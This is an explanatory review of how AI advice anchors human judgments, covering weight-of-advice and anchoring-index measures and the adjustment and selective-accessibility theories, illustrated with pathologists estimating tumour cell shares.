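# Anchoring-and-adjustment, selective accessibility and attribute substitution as explanations of reliance on AI advice

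## Measuring how far advice moves a judgment

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to end up close to a number they have just considered, called the anchor, even when it has nothing to do with the question. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with arbitrary numbers, such as the output of a roulette wheel. An AI recommendation can also be an anchor, and it appears to have much the same effect. People who see an algorithm's answer before settling on their own tend to finish nearer to it than they would have alone.

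Pathologists are often asked what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests on a tumour work only if the sample holds enough tumour DNA. They usually estimate the share by eye, since counting takes too long. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology experts. In an invented example, a pathologist who would say 40% working alone sees an AI system's estimate of 60% and answers 50%. The pull is the share of the distance to the advice that the answer moves. Here the answer moved 10 of the 20 points, so the pull is one half.

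Psychologists have three explanations for why an answer moves like this. Under insufficient adjustment, the pathologist starts from 60%, moves down towards more believable values and stops too soon. Under selective accessibility, considering 60% brings to mind whatever fits a high figure, such as the dense clusters in one corner of the image, and the estimate then rests on one-sided evidence. Under attribute substitution, the pathologist answers the easier question of what the system said instead of the hard question of how many cells are tumour cells, usually without noticing. It is also possible that the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist, in which case splitting the difference is sensible.

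### Answer, advice, answer

The most direct way to measure the pull is to ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, and the usual score from it is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}} = \frac{50 - 40}{60 - 40} = 0.5$$

A pathologist who ignores the AI scores 0, and one who copies it scores 1. Scores can also fall outside this range. If a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's estimate is 60%, dropping to 30% scores −0.5 and rising to 70% scores 1.5. Psychologists call movement away from the anchor contrast and movement towards it assimilation.

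The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. Researchers generally drop those cases, which can hide an effect of the advice. If the pathologist says 60%, the AI says 60% and the answer stays at 60%, the agreement may still have stopped the pathologist from taking a second look and coming down to 50%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio also becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. With a first answer of 59% and advice of 60%, a final answer of 61% gives a weight of 2 and a final answer of 57% gives −2. A two-point change means little on a task done by eye, but weights this extreme can dominate an average.

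A common remedy is to clip, setting every score below 0 to 0 and every score above 1 to 1. This has a cost. Suppose three pathologists all start at 40%, see 60% and finish at 30%, 50% and 60%. Their weights are −0.5, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.33. After clipping, the mean is 0.5, and the one person who moved away from the AI has turned into a person who ignored it. Rosbach and colleagues avoid out-of-range values differently, with a score that uses absolute distances:

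$$\frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

This measure also gives 0.5 for the pathologist who goes from 40% to 50%, and it matches the ordinary weight for any final answer between the first answer and the advice. Outside that interval, it doesn't show the direction of movement. A pathologist who moves towards the advice, from 40% to 45%, scores 0.25, and so does one who moves away from it, from 40% to 30%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and also fit a statistical model that keeps the direction.

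Mixed-effects regression is probably the better tool where there is enough data. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, argue for it because ratio formulas, though simple, bring several measurement problems. The researcher collects many judgments and estimates how much the final answers depend on the first answers and how much on the advice, rather than calculating a ratio for each case. A single case in which the first answer and the advice nearly agree therefore can't hugely inflate the result. The estimates are harder to interpret when the person and the system look at the same material. A pathologist and an AI will both tend to give high figures for a crowded slide, and the more closely their figures rise and fall together, the harder it is to tell which of them the final answer followed.

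After typing 40%, the pathologist has two numbers in mind, and the first answer may also act as an anchor, a problem that no formula removes. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, where they object to treating the weight of advice as a measure of anchoring. They argue that a person who stays close to the first answer and a person who moves close to the advice could both be anchored, but on different values. If the first answer did anchor the pathologist, 0.5 may understate how much the AI's figure would have influenced a colleague who had not given an estimate first.

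Researchers can separate the two answers in time, as Rosbach and colleagues did with a two-week gap, so that memory of the first answer fades. But a person's answers can also vary between sessions without any influence from advice. A pathologist whose typical reading of a slide is 45% might say 40% on the first day and 45% on the second while ignoring the AI, and the formula would still give a weight of 0.25. To distinguish this variation from the AI's influence, a study needs a comparison group that answers twice without seeing advice.

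The same mean weight can come from different patterns of reliance. A mean of 0.5 could come from a department in which everyone moves halfway to the AI's answer, or from one in which half the staff copy the AI and half ignore it, and a hospital would want to handle the two differently. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes earlier work in which people seem to have ignored the opinions farthest from their own and averaged the rest, so a single mean over all of the advice would describe neither response.

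### High and low anchors

Alternatively, researchers can show different groups different numbers without ever asking for an unaided answer. The gap between the groups' answers then shows how far the numbers moved their judgments.

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked subjects to estimate the percentage by moving up or down from the number on the wheel. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. The medians differed by 20 points even though the number on the wheel plainly had no bearing on United Nations membership.

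To compare this with other experiments one needs to take account of how far apart the anchors were. The anchoring index, in the form that Zong and Guo (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment*, use, divides the difference between the medians by the difference between the anchors:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median (high group)} - \text{median (low group)}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 10} = \frac{20}{55} \approx 0.36$$

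The index is 0 if the groups give the same median and 1 if each group repeats its anchor. It usually falls between the two.

It may seem odd that an experiment without unaided answers can measure a movement away from them. The reason is that they cancel. Suppose the two groups would have had the same median $m$ if left alone, and that everyone moves the same share $w$ of the way to the anchor. The medians are then

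$$(1-w)m + w \cdot \text{high anchor} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-w)m + w \cdot \text{low anchor}.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $m$ and leaves $w$ times the distance between the anchors, so the index equals $w$. If one group of pathologists saw an AI estimate of 60% and another saw 20%, and their medians were 50% and 30%, the index would be 20/40, or 0.5, the same as the single pathologist's weight of advice.

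The index measures the pull of each anchor only if both pull equally hard. Tversky and Kahneman report no group that answered without being given a number, so the index of 0.36 is compatible with quite different effects of the two anchors. If people would have said 35 without an anchor, the low anchor pulled their answers 0.40 of the distance from 35 to the anchor, and the high one 0.33. If they would have said 25, the low anchor had no effect and the high one pulled their answers half the distance.

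Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), deal with this by adding what they call a calibration group, which answers the questions with no anchor. They then choose as anchors the values at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. An anchor picked this way is high or low by the standards of ordinary guesses on that particular question, which makes it reasonable to pool questions about mountains with questions about populations. With an unanchored group in hand, a researcher can also compute the index separately for each anchor:

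$$\frac{\text{median (anchored group)} - \text{median (unanchored group)}}{\text{anchor} - \text{median (unanchored group)}}$$

This is the weight of advice again, with the medians of two groups standing in for one person's two answers.

The unanchored median has to come from people who actually answered without an anchor, though. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* used an official prevalence figure instead, because people in a preliminary survey found it too hard to estimate how common such diseases were without a hint. The resulting index mixes the anchor's effect with any error people would have made without it. People who already greatly overestimate how common food poisoning is would appear strongly anchored on any high number, even if they had never seen one.

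Comparing groups also doesn't show how strongly each person anchors. One can try to score individuals by asking each of them many anchored questions and measuring how close each answer lands to its anchor, but the scores are unreliable. Röseler and colleagues collected 41 studies with 9,825 participants and found that a person's score on one question correlated with the same person's score on another at only about 0.13. How close someone stays to the anchor when guessing the length of a river therefore barely predicts how close they will stay on the next question. The weight of advice is more consistent. *Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants in total and found high reliability for advice taking and none for anchoring. People seem to have fairly stable habits in how they weigh their own first answer against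 someone else's, but the low correlations for anchoring scores are a reason to doubt that those habits have much to do with anchoring.

### Yes-or-no judgments

Many recommendations cannot be partly followed. A pathologist, for example, may only have to decide whether a sample holds enough tumour cells for a genetic test, with 25% as the cut-off. The simplest measure is then agreement, which is how often people give the answer the system recommended. People may agree with correct advice because they found the right answer themselves, so researchers look mostly at agreement with wrong advice.

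Agreement with wrong advice has to be compared with how often people make the same mistakes without advice. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, asked 370 students to read 16 résumés and decide whether each applicant met a list of criteria. Students without advice were right 68.2% of the time, so they gave the wrong answer 31.8% of the time. Other students saw the verdict of a prescreening, labelled as the work of either a colleague or an AI program. When that verdict was wrong, they were right only 57.6% of the time, so they agreed with it in 42.4% of cases. The advice accounts for the difference between the two error rates, about 11 percentage points.

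Dividing the change in accuracy by the largest change possible gives something like a pull. Wrong advice could at most have spoiled the 68.2% of answers that were right, and it spoiled a net 10.6 points, or 0.16 of them. Correct advice raised accuracy to 72.7%, a gain of 4.5 points out of a possible 31.8, or 0.14. By this measure, students followed good and bad verdicts about equally. Bad verdicts changed accuracy more mainly because the students had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

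Switching is the yes-or-no counterpart of the weight of advice. People decide, see the advice and decide again, and the researcher counts how often they change to the recommended answer. Only disagreements can produce a switch, so *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's first decision, after a trial with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the advice confirmed. A trial that small is weak evidence for the design. Participants also learned that advice appeared only when the system disagreed, so they came to read a blank screen as agreement.

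Switching rates also depend on the choice of denominator. One rate of particular interest covers cases where a person switches from a correct first answer to wrong advice. Suppose a pathologist reads 100 samples, the first reading is right and the AI wrong on 20 of them, and the pathologist switches to the AI's answer on 5 of those 20. That is 5% of all readings but 25% of those where such a switch was possible. Rosbach and colleagues divide by all aided readings. This gives a fair idea of how often such errors would occur in a clinic, but the result depends as much on how often the AI is wrong as on how readily people follow it.

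Yes-or-no measures also miss changes that don't cross the cut-off. The pathologist who went from 40% to 50% was above the 25% cut-off before and after, so she counts as unmoved, while a colleague who went from 24% to 26% counts as having switched completely.

### From a pull to a bias

The weight of advice and the anchoring index do not depend on the right answer. The pathologist who moved from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5 whether the sample holds 50% tumour cells or 35%. In the first case the advice led to the correct estimate, and in the second it tripled the error.

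Researchers who study the harm use a narrower term, automation bias, for errors people make by relying on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence. Copying a wrong 60% from the screen would be an error of commission. Missing a patch of tumour because the software had not marked it would be an error of omission. The weight of advice cannot measure this second error because there is no recommended number to move towards.

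Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, point out that researchers have used the word "anchoring" for the procedure of showing people a number, for the result that answers land too close to the number, and for the mental process that might produce the result. The result is easily confused with the process. In the wheel of fortune study, 10 and 65 led to different estimates, but Tversky and Kahneman had instructed people to move up or down from the number. The difference is therefore not good evidence that people adjust from a starting point when nobody has told them to. A pathologist's 50% is no better evidence, since any of the three accounts could produce it.

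Chapman and Johnson mostly confine themselves to numbers that carry no information, because a shift towards such a number is clearly a bias. An AI estimate usually does carry information, so a shift of the same size may reflect bias, good sense or some of each. Hütter and Fiedler's *Advice taking under uncertainty* reports four experiments that presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still moved their answers. The pathologist might therefore have shifted by some of the 10 points even if the 60 had come from spinning a wheel.

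## Theory: starting from the recommendation and adjusting too little

Insufficient adjustment is the oldest of the three explanations. Tversky and Kahneman proposed it in the 1974 paper that reported the wheel of fortune experiment. The wheel gave people a starting value, but people can also produce one themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and others to estimate the same product written from 1 up to 8. Someone who multiplies the first four numbers and guesses the rest starts from 1,680 in the descending version but only 24 in the ascending one. The true answer is 40,320, and people guessed higher when the large numbers came first.

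### The test-and-adjust loop

Chapman and Johnson describe an explanation that Quattrone and colleagues gave in 1981 for why people stop adjusting too soon. On this account, people are unsure of the true value and would accept a range of values, called the plausible range. They adjust from the anchor until they are just inside that range, then stop. A pathologist who would accept anything from 30% to 50% therefore ends near 50% if the AI's estimate is 80%, and near 30% if it is 10%. A less certain colleague, who would accept anything from 20% to 60%, ends near 60% after seeing the same 80%. As the explanation predicts, Quattrone's team found more anchoring on questions with a wide plausible range.

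In 2001, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich expressed this idea as a loop. A person tests whether the current value is plausible, adjusts it if it isn't, and repeats this until a value passes. If the first pathologist starts from an AI estimate of 80% and adjusts in steps of 5 points, she rejects 80, 75, 70, 65, 60 and 55 and accepts 50. She would also have accepted 45 or 40, but she stops before testing them.

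If the AI's estimate is 45%, it passes the first test and she adopts it without adjusting. On this account, a person can copy a recommendation without any special trust in the system, as long as the number is believable.

Adjustments may stay small for reasons besides the plausible range. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) presents evidence that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the outcome would fall within a smaller distance of the anchor rather than a larger one. Presumably a 20-point adjustment feels extreme to someone who has just been thinking about a 5-point one. The pathologist might then stop at 60% even though she finds that figure a little hard to believe.

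### Adjustment as a number of steps

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the loop as an equation. Let $s$ be the size of a step, $p$ the time each step takes, and $n$ the largest number of steps the person will make. After time $t$,

$$\text{adjustment}(t) = \begin{cases} \lfloor t/p \rfloor \cdot s & \text{if } t < n \cdot p \\ n \cdot s & \text{if } t \geq n \cdot p \end{cases}$$

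The brackets around $t/p$ round down, so an unfinished step does not change the answer. Suppose the advice is 80 and the pathologist moves down 5 points every 2 seconds, for at most 6 steps. After 4 seconds she has taken two steps and would answer 70. After 12 seconds she has taken all six and would answer 50, and more time would not change her answer. If her unaided answer would have been 40, the pull falls from 0.75 at 4 seconds to 0.25 at 12.

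The equation does not include the plausible range. It sets a maximum of six steps, but the pathologist may stop there because she has reached a believable value or because she has run out of patience. To predict her answer to more extreme advice, we need to know which reason applies. If the AI's estimate were 95, a pathologist who stops at the edge of her range would take nine steps and still answer 50, while one who gives up after six steps would answer 65.

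Equal steps are also a simplification. Frech and colleagues had people record every adjustment they made in a price negotiation, and Röseler and colleagues found in those data that the steps got smaller as the negotiation went on. The steps all ran in one direction, as the loop requires. But people normally haggle by making smaller and smaller concessions, so this is weak evidence about how people estimate quantities.

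The equation adds the prediction that anyone interrupted before the last step should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues did not find this in their own four experiments.

### Anchors that people think of themselves

By 2000 many researchers doubted that adjustment explained the standard anchoring experiments at all. If people stop adjusting early to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them adjust more. Chapman and Johnson found three results in which payment made no difference and one in which it had a marginal effect. In one of the three null results, a prize for accuracy lowered people's ratings of how much the anchor had influenced them, but not the influence itself.

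In one study, the anchor also appeared to change people's beliefs before they had produced any estimate to adjust. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their low anchor so that 15% of an unanchored group had guessed below it. When they asked other people whether the true value was higher or lower than that anchor, many more than 15% chose lower. Chapman and Johnson concluded that anchoring does not require adjustment.

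Epley and Gilovich thought researchers had been wrong to focus on anchors given to people rather than ones people come up with themselves. Asked when George Washington became president, many Americans think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence. They know this is too early, so they adjust to a later year. People estimating the freezing point of vodka may likewise start from that of water, and people estimating how long elephants are pregnant may start from nine months. Unlike a number from a wheel, such an anchor is "known to be incorrect but close to the correct answer" (*Are adjustments insufficient?*, 2004).

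*Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001) reports three experiments comparing anchors people generate themselves with anchors they are given. In the first, people described how they had reached their answers, and they mentioned adjusting only when they had generated the anchor themselves. In the other two, Epley and Gilovich had people nod or shake their heads while they answered. Nodding is meant to make people readier to accept whatever value they have in mind, so they should stop adjusting sooner. People who nodded did give answers closer to the anchor than people who shook their heads, but only for self-generated anchors.

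The head movements are the more convincing evidence, since people often can't report accurately how they reached an answer. If nodding generally kept answers near any number, it would have done so with supplied anchors too. But the comparison was not entirely clean, because the two kinds of anchor came with different questions. The researchers also had to drop people who had not thought of the expected anchor, about 21% of participants in the second experiment, so the self-generated questions were left with only those who knew the relevant fact.

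Adjusting from an anchor causes no bias if people adjust far enough, so in the 2004 paper Epley and Gilovich tested whether they do. They compared estimates with the correct answers, and compared people who had started from different anchors. Adjustments from self-generated anchors tended to fall short. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, published in 2006, argues that this happens because people stop at a plausible value unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Alcohol, time pressure and a second mental task all reduced adjustment, though FORRT's online replication atlas entry, also titled *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to repeat this work.

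In 2005 Epley and Gilovich found that paying people for accuracy increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from supplied ones, a contrast that persuaded most researchers. They concluded that only self-generated anchors trigger adjustment. For supplied anchors they accepted selective accessibility, which involves no adjustment and is therefore consistent with incentives having no effect.

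### Supplied anchors and knowing which way to go

That conclusion assumes that someone who tries harder will always move further from the anchor. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, argue that this assumption is wrong. Someone who guesses the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the number 500,000 might say 520,000 without much confidence that the true number is higher. If they are then offered money for accuracy, they have no reason to go further up, and they may well worry that they went the wrong way. This worry doesn't arise with 1776. Simmons and colleagues argue that people adjust from both kinds of anchor, but that the two kinds differ in whether people know which way to adjust.

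The researchers first checked what people believe about their own adjustments. Students saw the figure 1,200 miles, estimated the distance from Detroit to Phoenix, and then said whether they thought their estimate was too high or too low. Among those who knew from the start that the distance was below 1,200 miles, 51% thought they had not moved far enough from that anchor, compared with 27% of those who had to work out for themselves whether it was above or below. Three other questions showed the same pattern, with gaps of 15 to 19 percentage points.

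In a second study, Simmons and colleagues gave 249 students ten questions with high or low anchors, told half the students the correct direction to adjust, and offered some a chance to win $100 for being the most accurate. The prize reduced the anchoring index on all ten questions among students who knew the direction. It had no reliable effect on the other students, consistent with the earlier null result.

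The researchers also found that they could make each kind of anchor behave like the other. In one experiment, people gave an answer and could then revise it for a prize. If the supplied anchor was absurd, such as 85 °F for Montreal in December, they moved further from it, by 0.26 standard deviations on average. If it was believable, such as 39 °F, they moved slightly back towards it. In another experiment, people estimated either the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human or the average body temperature of a bobcat. Both questions bring normal human temperature to mind, but only on the first is it obvious which way to adjust. When offered a prize, people moved away from the anchor on the human question and back towards it on the bobcat question.

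This is good evidence that Epley and Gilovich's contrast was at least partly about direction, but weaker evidence for the loop, because a student who knows that the answer lies below 1,200 miles and wants to win $100 might think harder about American geography without stepping down from 1,200. Some of the results are also statistically fragile. A version of the Montreal experiment with separate groups had only 57 participants and relied on one-tailed tests. The revised theory is also harder to refute, because effort can now move people away from the anchor, towards it or not at all, depending on whether they think they have gone too far.

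Simmons and colleagues also point out that both explanations can be true. An anchor could bring one-sided evidence to mind, and the person could then use that evidence to adjust from the anchor.

### Stopping early to save time

Researchers have blamed insufficient adjustment on a lack of effort as well as on uncertainty. Chapman and Johnson describe a study by Kruger, who explained people's tendency to rate themselves above average as anchoring on their own ability and adjusting too little for everyone else's. The tendency grew when people had to keep a string of digits in mind. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and colleagues argue that this kind of shortcut, which psychologists often treat as a failing, may be the best use of limited time.

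Their model, set out in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), starts with a person who has some knowledge of the unknown quantity and a current estimate. The person considers a small change to the estimate and accepts or rejects it partly by chance, with more probable values having a better chance of acceptance. With enough steps the starting point would stop mattering. But every step takes time, so the person makes the number of steps $n$ that minimises the expected error plus the cost of the time:

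$$\text{total cost}(n) = \text{expected } |\text{estimate after } n \text{ steps} - \text{true value}| + n \cdot (\text{cost of a step})$$

As a simplified example that leaves out chance, suppose the true share of tumour cells is 40%, the pathologist starts from the AI's 80%, and each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap. Suppose also that the time a step takes matters as much to her as 5 points of error. The first three steps are worth taking because they reduce her error by 10, 7.5 and about 5.6 points. A fourth would reduce it by only 4.2, so she stops at about 57%. If the time for a step mattered only as much as 3 points of error, she would take five steps and stop just under 50%. Halving how much the time matters to her has the same effect on where she stops as doubling how much error matters, since only the ratio counts.

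In Epley and Gilovich's account, the pathologist keeps adjusting until a value looks plausible, whereas in Lieder's the pathologist settles in advance how many steps are worthwhile, and some of those steps may go the wrong way. Lieder's model also does not distinguish between supplied and self-generated anchors. Using an earlier version of the model, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) showed in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that decisions can be fairly accurate long before the influence of the starting point has disappeared.

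*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people respond to penalties for time and for error. Participants saw when a commuter had reached a bus stop, the timetable and examples of past delays, then predicted when the commuter would get on a bus. They earned up to 100 points per prediction. Depending on the condition, they lost 30 points for each second they took, 10 points for each unit of error, both or neither. The researchers then used regression to infer a starting point for people's estimates and how far they had moved from it, as a share of the distance to the correct time.

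In the first experiment, which supplied no anchor, the 24 people analyzed covered 57.8% of the distance when they lost points only for errors and 19.6% when they lost points only for time. In the second, 43 people first judged whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. They covered 44.4% of the distance when they lost points only for errors and 24.5% when they lost points only for time. The incentives therefore mattered for supplied anchors too, in line with Simmons and colleagues.

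This may not be adjustment from an anchor. The correct departure times were random draws, so even a perfect forecaster would have predicted too late for short delays and too early for long ones, which is the pattern the analysis treats as anchoring. The starting points inferred from people's answers were also far from the anchors. The low anchor was 3 minutes after the first bus was due and the high anchor was 3 minutes after the second, or about 23 minutes after the first in Lieder and colleagues' example timetable, but the inferred starting points were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes. People seem to have begun near a typical delay and shifted a little towards the number in the question. Röseler and colleagues also doubt that the task is similar enough to ordinary anchoring experiments to count as one. The experiments do show that people put more work into an estimate when errors are penalised more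 and time is penalised less.

For AI advice, this idea changes what one would try to fix. A pathologist who stops early because she has 60 more slides to read might check more if checking took less time, but a lecture on anchoring would not help. Her stopping point still may not be best for the patient, because the time she saves is her own and most of the harm from an error falls on the patient.

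### Where an AI recommendation fits

An AI recommendation comes from outside the person, like the number from a wheel of fortune. If Epley and Gilovich were right that people adjust only from anchors they generate themselves, insufficient adjustment explains little about the effect of AI advice, and one of the other accounts has to explain why people's estimates move toward the recommendation. If Simmons and colleagues are right, the source of the number matters less than whether the person knows which direction to adjust.

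A pathologist who sees 60% on the screen usually can't tell at a glance whether the true share is higher or lower, so she is like someone guessing about bobcats. Asking her to try harder may then leave her answer where it was or bring it closer to the AI's. But if the AI's estimate is 95% and half of the slide is plainly healthy tissue, the direction is obvious. It is also fairly clear if she has learned that the software often mistakes immune cells for tumour cells and so tends to overestimate. The AI's estimate is then rather like 1776, a useful number that she knows is wrong in a particular direction.

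Even so, a recommendation, unlike the wheel or 1776, is offered as the correct answer. Participants in the bus experiments adjusted less from supplied anchors than from self-generated ones, and Lieder and colleagues suggest that people may take a supplied number as a hint that the truth is nearby. With an AI system, the hint is explicit and often correct. A reasonably accurate system will also mostly give estimates inside the user's plausible range, where the loop ends before the first step. The stepwise part of the account therefore applies mainly to recommendations that look wrong.

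It is also unclear where the steps begin. A pathologist who has already written down 40% may start from her own figure and move towards the AI's 60%, in which case adjusting too little means following the advice too little. Two steps of 5 points take her to 50% from either starting point. If she had time for only one step, she would answer 55% starting from the recommendation and 45% starting from her own estimate.

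## Theory: the recommendation brings matching evidence to mind

The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed the selective accessibility model largely to explain why believable anchors affect estimates even though they give people no reason to adjust. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) cites a study by Northcraft and Neale in which people valued a house after seeing one of four listing prices between $65,900 and $83,900. All four were close enough to the real listing price of $74,900 to be believable, yet the valuations still followed the price people saw. Strack and Mussweiler argue that an anchor changes which facts a person has in mind when answering.

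### Testing the number, then using what comes to mind

Suppose someone asks whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. On this model, people consider whether it might be exactly 3,000 miles long, and mostly look for reasons why it might. They may picture the river running from the northern border of the United States to the southern one. If the question had mentioned 200 miles, they might have pictured only the stretch in Louisiana. Psychologists call this hypothesis-consistent testing. It is often an efficient way to answer the question, but it leaves people with a one-sided set of facts.

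Those facts then stay easy to recall, an effect known as semantic priming. People recognise "robin" as a word faster if they have just seen "bird". Someone estimating the length of the Mississippi then relies on whatever comes to mind most easily, in this case a river crossing a whole country. The estimate is high even if everything the person recalled is true.

Mussweiler and Strack named both steps in the title of *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999). Chapman and Johnson, who propose a similar account in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999), describe an experiment from that paper. People considered a high or low figure for the length of the river Elbe and then listed what came to mind. Those given the high figure tended to list things that suggested a long river, and those given the low figure tended to list things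 that suggested a short one.

*Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, 2004) describes a test of the priming step. People judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, and then had to recognise words as quickly as they could. They recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after the high price, and words such as "VW" faster after the low price. This is the most direct support for the model, although several later tests have produced evidence against it.

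The model applies only when people have to think about the thing they are judging. People who know the length of the Mississippi can compare it with the anchor, and even those who don't can reject 25,000 miles at once because no river is that long.

### Three experiments from 1997

In the first of Strack and Mussweiler's three studies, 32 students compared the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral with a given figure in metres and then estimated the landmark's size. Half of them made both judgments about the same dimension, such as the height of the gate. The others switched dimensions, so they might compare the gate's height with 150 metres and then estimate its width. If an anchor works only because the number is fresh in memory, switching should make no difference.

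Switching dimensions made a large difference. Students who did not switch estimated the gate at an average of 82.5 metres after the high anchor of 150 and 30 metres after the low anchor of 25, an anchoring index of 0.42 using means instead of medians. Among those who switched, the averages were 45 and 32.3 metres, an index of 0.10. For the cathedral, the index fell from 0.71 to 0.02. The model explains this easily, since reasons to think a building is tall help little in judging how wide it is. But each group had only eight students. Chapman and Johnson also mention a conflicting result from Wilson and colleagues, in which a number that people had compared with the count of physicians in a phone book affected their later estimates of how many countries belong to the United Nations.

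The second study, also with 32 students, changed the object being judged instead of the dimension. Students compared the average winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20 °C or −50 °C, then estimated the temperature either there or in Hawaii. A parallel question switched from Aristotle's year of birth to Kant's. Estimates for the Antarctic followed the anchor, averaging −38.8 °C after −20 °C and −51.5 °C after −50 °C. Estimates for Hawaii moved slightly in the opposite direction, averaging 22.3 °C and 23.3 °C. Strack and Mussweiler argue that thoughts of extreme cold don't help people estimate Hawaii's temperature, so people use them as a comparison, which makes Hawaii seem warmer. The one-degree contrast effect is small, but the difference between the two patterns was statistically significant across both questions.

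Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, note that Strack and Mussweiler borrowed this explanation of contrast from earlier work. In Brewer and Chapman's own experiment, students rated the likelihood or controllability of extreme health hazards and then of moderate ones. The extreme hazards pushed ratings of the moderate ones in the opposite direction only when both ratings used the same scale, and only for the first moderate hazard. By the same reasoning, an AI estimate of 90% for one slide might make the next slide seem emptier than it is if the two are very different, but the effect would probably fade quickly.

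The third study measured response times. If believable anchors make people search their memory and impossible ones don't, a believable anchor should slow down the comparison and speed up the estimate that follows. Strack and Mussweiler analysed 67 students' answers to eight questions. Converted back from the logarithms they report, typical comparison times were about 7.2 seconds with believable anchors and 6.5 with impossible ones. The estimate then took about 4.4 seconds after a believable anchor and 6.6 after an impossible one.

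With believable anchors, people who spent longer on the comparison tended to make the estimate faster, but the correlation was only −0.21. These times fit the model, but they would also fit people taking a believable number as a rough answer and adjusting it slightly, which would also be quick and would not require one-sided recall.

### Gandhi's age at death

One of the eight questions was about Gandhi's age at death, with impossible anchors of 9 and 140. People given 9 answered 50.1 on average, and people given 140 answered 66.7. Nobody could have taken either number as a serious suggestion, and everyone knew whether the true age was higher or lower.

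If people simply adjusted from the anchor, those who started from 140 would come down until they reached the highest age they would believe. It is hard to see why that would be 67. Strack and Mussweiler's believable anchors for this question were 64 and 79, set about one standard deviation below and above the average guess of an unanchored group, so that average must have been about 71 or 72. Anyone coming down from 140 would have passed 85, 80 and 75, all reasonable ages, before reaching 67. The answers of people who started from 9 are easier to explain, since 50 may be near the lowest age people would accept.

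The figures also fit poorly with psychologists' usual description of this example, which Mussweiler and colleagues cite as a case of estimates moving towards 140. The average of 66.7 is below the average unaided guess, so it seems that only the 9 affected the answers. The lower believable anchor even produced the higher average, 99.6 after 64 compared with 67.9 after 79. An average of 99.6 suggests that a few wild answers distorted the result, which can easily happen when only about 17 people answer each version. The eight questions together are better evidence. High and low anchors produced answers 0.42 standard deviations apart when the anchors were impossible and 0.17 apart when they were believable, though the difference between those gaps was not quite significant.

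Selective accessibility does not explain impossible anchors well either, because people can reject 140 without thinking about Gandhi in particular. In 1997 Strack and Mussweiler allowed that people might adjust from such anchors. In the 2004 account, which combines the two ideas, people first adjust from 140 to something believable, say 90, and then test whether Gandhi lived to 90, which might bring to mind photographs of a frail old man. A pathologist who sees an AI estimate of 100% for a slide with obvious healthy tissue could likewise come down to 70% and then find reasons for that figure.

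### From memory to the slide

Strack and Mussweiler built their model for questions that people answer from memory. A pathologist has the evidence in front of her, so the testing step becomes a matter of where she looks. Suppose a slide has six regions with equal numbers of cells. Tumour cells make up 60% of three dense regions and 20% of three sparse ones, so the correct answer is 40%. If an AI estimate of 60% leads her to examine all three dense regions but only one sparse one, the average of what she has seen is

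$$\frac{60 + 60 + 60 + 20}{4} = 50\%.$$

An AI estimate of 20% could lead her to examine three sparse regions and one dense one, and she would answer 30%.

The estimate may also affect what she notices within a region. Someone checking for a high figure may notice the clusters of large, dark nuclei and overlook the small immune cells between them, which count towards the total. Some cells are hard to classify. If she has just been looking at tumour cells, she may take an unclear cell for another tumour cell, whereas after an estimate of 20% she might have taken it for normal tissue.

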